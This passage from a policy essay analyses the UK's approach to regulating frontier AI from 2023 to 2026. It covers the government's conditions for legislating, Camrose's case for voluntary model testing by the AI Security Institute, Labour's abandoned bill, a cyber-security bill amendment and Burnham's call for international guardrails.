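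Within days the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce would drive overall strategy with the help of a prime ministerial adviser. Online safety went to the culture department, and most of DSIT's science work went to the renamed business department. The government did not say in this announcement what would happen to the central AI risk function or who would coordinate regulators.

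Camrose had imagined that the function might one day leave central government, but Burnham moved AI strategy closer to the Prime Minister. This could help with risks that cut across departments, because the Cabinet Office is better placed than DSIT was to make other departments cooperate. However, the government said the taskforce's purpose was growth, prosperity and better public services, and did not mention risk. The reorganisation also showed that a non-statutory function has less protection than Holmes's AI authority would have had, because a Prime Minister can move or close such a function without asking Parliament to change the law.

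Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, feared that breaking up DSIT could disrupt work on AI regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, expected more uncertainty and a loss of focus, just as DSIT had recovered from the upheaval of its own creation. Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee was still asking ministers where the department's teams would go, Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported. When Privacy Laws & Business published *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, it was also not yet known which department would sponsor one of the regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office.

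## Why binding rules for the most capable AI were to wait

The UK government admitted in its February 2024 response that its approach did not work as well for the most capable models. A hospital and an employer might both rely on software built on the same general-purpose model, so one flaw in the model could cause harm in both. The government accepted that these systems did not "currently fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator", and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train them. Developers of the most capable models therefore had the least clear legal responsibilities, although their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks.

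The government still thought it was too early to bind these developers by law, and Camrose had been defending the delay since the previous autumn.

### The conditions for legislating

In the response, the government set conditions for introducing binding measures:

1. Existing ways of reducing the risks are no longer adequate.
2. The government has identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
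3. It is not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. It has concluded that existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks effectively.
5. It is confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

This test was demanding because meeting the first four conditions would only lead the government to consider a law, and it would have to meet the fifth before legislating. According to Hansard (2023), Camrose had described a simpler test to the Lords in November 2023, saying the government might legislate once there was evidence of substantial risks that non-statutory measures could not deal with.

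The conditions also worked against each other. The government expected to learn what to put in a law largely by testing models that companies handed over voluntarily. If companies cooperated fully, the third condition would not hold and there would be no law. If they stopped cooperating, the government would have less of the evidence it needed for the second and fifth conditions.

The government summed up its position by saying that countries would need to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured". It did not say how an outsider could tell when that had happened, how much testing would be enough or who would decide. The questions it still wanted to discuss with experts included "when should the government and regulators intervene?" The third condition comes closest to an observable sign, since a company might openly refuse to take part.

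### Which developers the rules would cover

The government wanted any new rules to cover only the few companies building the most powerful general-purpose models. It proposed to identify them with thresholds that it could change quickly, based on forecasts of what models would be able to do. The forecasts would use training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model, and capability benchmarking, which means testing what a model can do in high-risk areas such as cyberattacks.

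Compute and capability tests each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, so a regulator could learn of a powerful model early. But compute is a rough guide to ability, because better algorithms can produce the same ability with less of it. Tests measure ability more directly, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, and developers do not always know beforehand what a model will be able to do. The government thought the combination predicted capabilities reasonably well for the time being. It gave no figures and left open how to combine the two measures.

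Developers above the thresholds would have to follow the white paper's principles. They might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks, meet corporate governance standards, or act against misuse and unfair bias. The government left highly capable specialised systems for later because an existing regulator was more likely to cover them.

The thresholds the government had already outlined would partly address one of its main reasons for waiting, the worry that a law would soon be out of date. Parliament could put the duties in an Act and let ministers adjust the thresholds as models improved.

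### Camrose's argument

Camrose argued that a law on frontier AI written without enough evidence would probably be a bad one. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November 2023 that AI was "fully understood by precisely nobody", and that the evidence for a good law did not yet exist anywhere in the world. In its response, the government warned that a law written without this evidence could fail to address the risks, quickly become outdated or stifle innovation.

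Voluntary testing would supply the missing evidence. Camrose said that testing and revising the arrangements would lead to "smarter interventions", and that this approach "brings the industry with us". His official Lizzie Greenhalgh added that the AI Safety Institute could start work at once, whereas legislation took time. Legislation would come last, and Camrose set no timetable for it. He said the government had "no philosophical objection" to it, and he suspected that binding requirements on both regulators and companies would inevitably come at some point.

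Two weeks earlier he had made the same case in the chamber, where he called the government "by no means anti legislation". When Lord Clement-Jones asked Camrose if he was embarrassed that ministers seemed to give pedicabs a higher priority than AI, Camrose quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who then worked for Meta. LeCun had compared regulating AI at that stage to regulating commercial air travel in 1925.

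The comparison does not help Camrose much, because Britain had passed air navigation laws in 1919 and 1920 and was licensing pilots and certifying aircraft by 1925. Those rules were basic, and governments rewrote them as they learned more from flights and crashes. Camrose also called LeCun one of the "three godfathers of AI". The other two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have since called for binding regulation, as Clement-Jones reminded peers in 2026.

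Camrose's case for waiting was stronger for detailed safety standards. If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, Parliament cannot sensibly write the method into law. But this is a much weaker reason not to require companies to report incidents or give the government access to their models, because such duties would produce evidence. The government noted in its response that the United States was already exploring mandatory reporting for the most powerful systems.

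### The objections

At the second reading of his bill in March 2024, Lord Holmes asked what the government would know in 12 months that it did not already know. The government had described the work it would do but had not said what findings would be enough for it to legislate. When Camrose replied to Lord Empey that May about the coming summit in South Korea, he gave no date for legislation.

Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, called Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's position incoherent. Sunak had held a summit on the dangers of frontier AI while promising not to "rush to regulate". The two are compatible if the dangers are some way off and research is likely to clarify them soon, but harder to reconcile if models improve faster than the government's understanding of them.

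Lord Browne of Ladyton had made a more commercial objection in November 2023. He expected British companies to follow American and European rules anyway to sell in those markets, which would leave Britain with "external regulation and none of our own". Camrose replied that British regulation should work smoothly with other countries' rules and that many existing laws already applied to AI. This did not really address Browne's worry that other countries would write the rules.

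Peers also questioned whether ministers had become too close to the companies. Lord Fairfax of Cameron suspected "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests. Baroness Stowell had already asked Camrose how he avoided this. He replied that the government would not have done a good job if the only companies to succeed in AI were those that had succeeded before. He said large companies had dominated the guest list at Bletchley Park because they were closest to producing frontier models, and that the government would help smaller ones with skills, computing power and public trust in AI.

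This was a reasonable answer about competition, but a government can help start-ups and still let large companies shape the rules. Donelan did not help the government's case by presenting the leading companies' support as an endorsement of the policy. None of this shows that the companies had captured the government, but it depended on their goodwill for access to models, which gave them some influence over what it could ask of them.

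The Bishop of Leeds suggested that voluntary agreements might give the government some control over the technology but not over the commercial drive behind it. Camrose said he would not call commercial motives the principal driver. Ten weeks later, the government warned in its response of "intense competition between companies" and accepted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

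The bishop also asked what penalty a company would face if it refused to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said the company might be breaking an existing rule and be penalised for that. If it wasn't, he said, its refusal would show that the government needed to regulate quickly. This was his clearest account of what would trigger a law, but the company could release its model while Parliament was still debating the bill.

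Delay matters most for models that developers release openly, because a law passed after the release could restrict later models but do little about the copies already in circulation. Camrose told the committee that he would be very much in favour of open source if AI could somehow stay at its current level, but that the risk of misuse would become much more serious as models grew more powerful.

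### What voluntary testing delivered

The voluntary system began before the Bletchley summit, when Donelan asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies. All seven did, which Camrose called "a race to the top". The government also described nine safety practices for companies to consider, including planning in advance how to manage the risks of more capable models. Leading companies promised the AI Safety Institute priority access to their systems.

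The institute did not intend to certify any model as safe, because it doubted that existing methods could justify doing so. If it found a dangerous capability, it would work with the developer on safeguards and involve the rest of government where appropriate. It had no power to stop a release. Camrose confirmed that no Chinese company had joined the testing agreements with Britain. The participants were mostly American, along with the French company Mistral AI. The government could therefore be confident that "all relevant parties" would take part only if it did not yet consider Chinese developers relevant.

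The testing has nevertheless achieved a good deal. In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd told peers that the institute had tested over 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings (Hansard, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, said the institute was the only non-American government body to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. This supports Camrose's view that companies would cooperate without a law.

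Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, thought the Mythos case showed that companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. Labour's Lord Watson of Invergowrie pointed out that Anthropic had chosen not to release the model to the public, and that a company more interested in profit might choose differently. Watson's point is the stronger one for policy, since one developer's good behaviour is weak evidence of how others will behave.

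Keeping access also takes effort. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A legal right of access would have put the government in a stronger position in those talks.

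### Labour's promise and Camrose in opposition

The government had promised a series of expert discussion papers and a further statement on the most capable systems, but Labour won the general election in July 2024 and the decision became its own. In that month's King's Speech, Labour committed to binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Camrose had expected such rules eventually, so the parties appeared to disagree mainly about timing.

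When peers debated the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report that November, Camrose spoke about regulation in general and did not address binding rules for the most capable AI. He argued that regulation should rest on principles because prescriptive rules soon become obsolete and rely on "rigid definitions of highly dynamic concepts". He thought existing regulators should still do most of the regulating, with central support. He was willing to see a single AI body take over the central functions but did not think it essential yet. He asked whether Labour broadly agreed, without mentioning its promise on frontier developers or his own government's conditions for legislating.

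Camrose's objection to rigid definitions is sensible, but his government had designed its adjustable thresholds to avoid them. He also warned that an AI company that disliked British copyright rules could train its models abroad. This is a serious problem for any national AI law, although a country can still set conditions for models that companies offer to its residents.

For about a year, Labour stood by its promise to legislate. In a letter to Lord Effingham, Twycross (2025) wrote that ministers were "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". She added that they were still refining their proposals and that any law had to fit a broader global approach. Keir Starmer's government never introduced the bill, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention one.

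The following month, Watson asked why ministers had dropped the policy. Lloyd's defence, that regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them, was a poor answer for frontier models. The Conservative government had accepted in 2024 that regulating use could miss the risks of these models, so it had proposed rules for developers.

The Conservatives' position had not changed much either. In the same debate, Lord Markham cited Camrose to defend a period of non-statutory implementation, and praised the testing institute. In the July exchange in Hansard about regulators' workload, the viscount who was very probably Camrose also asked whether Labour planned to give regulators any duties beyond those in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and whether the new Prime Minister supported leaving most AI regulation to them.

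### The cyber security bill

That bill is the closest the government has come to binding rules for frontier developers. Its main purpose is to protect essential services such as energy, health and water from cyberattacks. On 12 October 2026 Narayan said that ministers were considering how to strengthen it against AI cyber risks and loss of control, including through near-miss reporting. A week later the government tabled an amendment.

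Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with sanctions for those who refused. If an energy company used a model, for example, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith opposes the change. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more limited purpose of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, so much of the practical effect is still undecided.

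Smith objected that ministers had added a major power late in the bill's passage, leaving little time for scrutiny. She also cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union. The difference between the UK and the EU somewhat supports Camrose's worry that regulation has drawbacks. But the UK had delays even without a general AI law, so avoiding one had not guaranteed quick access.

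Even if the amendment passes, it will leave gaps, because a model could pose a serious risk without being important to an essential service. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee action when the government and a company disagreed about a model's safety. It proposed targeted legislation and suggested that developers might also need a statutory duty to prevent harm, alongside an international convention.

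### Burnham's international route

Twelve days later, Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which systems might build their successors without human control. He called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

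Burnham wants countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also promised to pass the cyber security bill and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI, but he announced no general law for frontier developers.

There is a good case for seeking international agreement, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Camrose would probably agree, since a peer who was very probably Camrose told the Lords, in an exchange published in Hansard, that standards were "either internationally observed and accepted or pointless". But that claim is too strong, because a duty to report incidents to the British government would be useful even if no other country had one. An international agreement would probably also need national laws before it could bind companies.

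Camrose's argument for waiting is weaker now than it was in 2023, because ministers have a much better idea of what they want from developers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that mandatory safety rules could take most of their content from voluntary principles agreed at the Seoul summit, which Camrose had mentioned to Empey. Camrose described a similar sequence, with voluntary practice first and law later. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute test their models.
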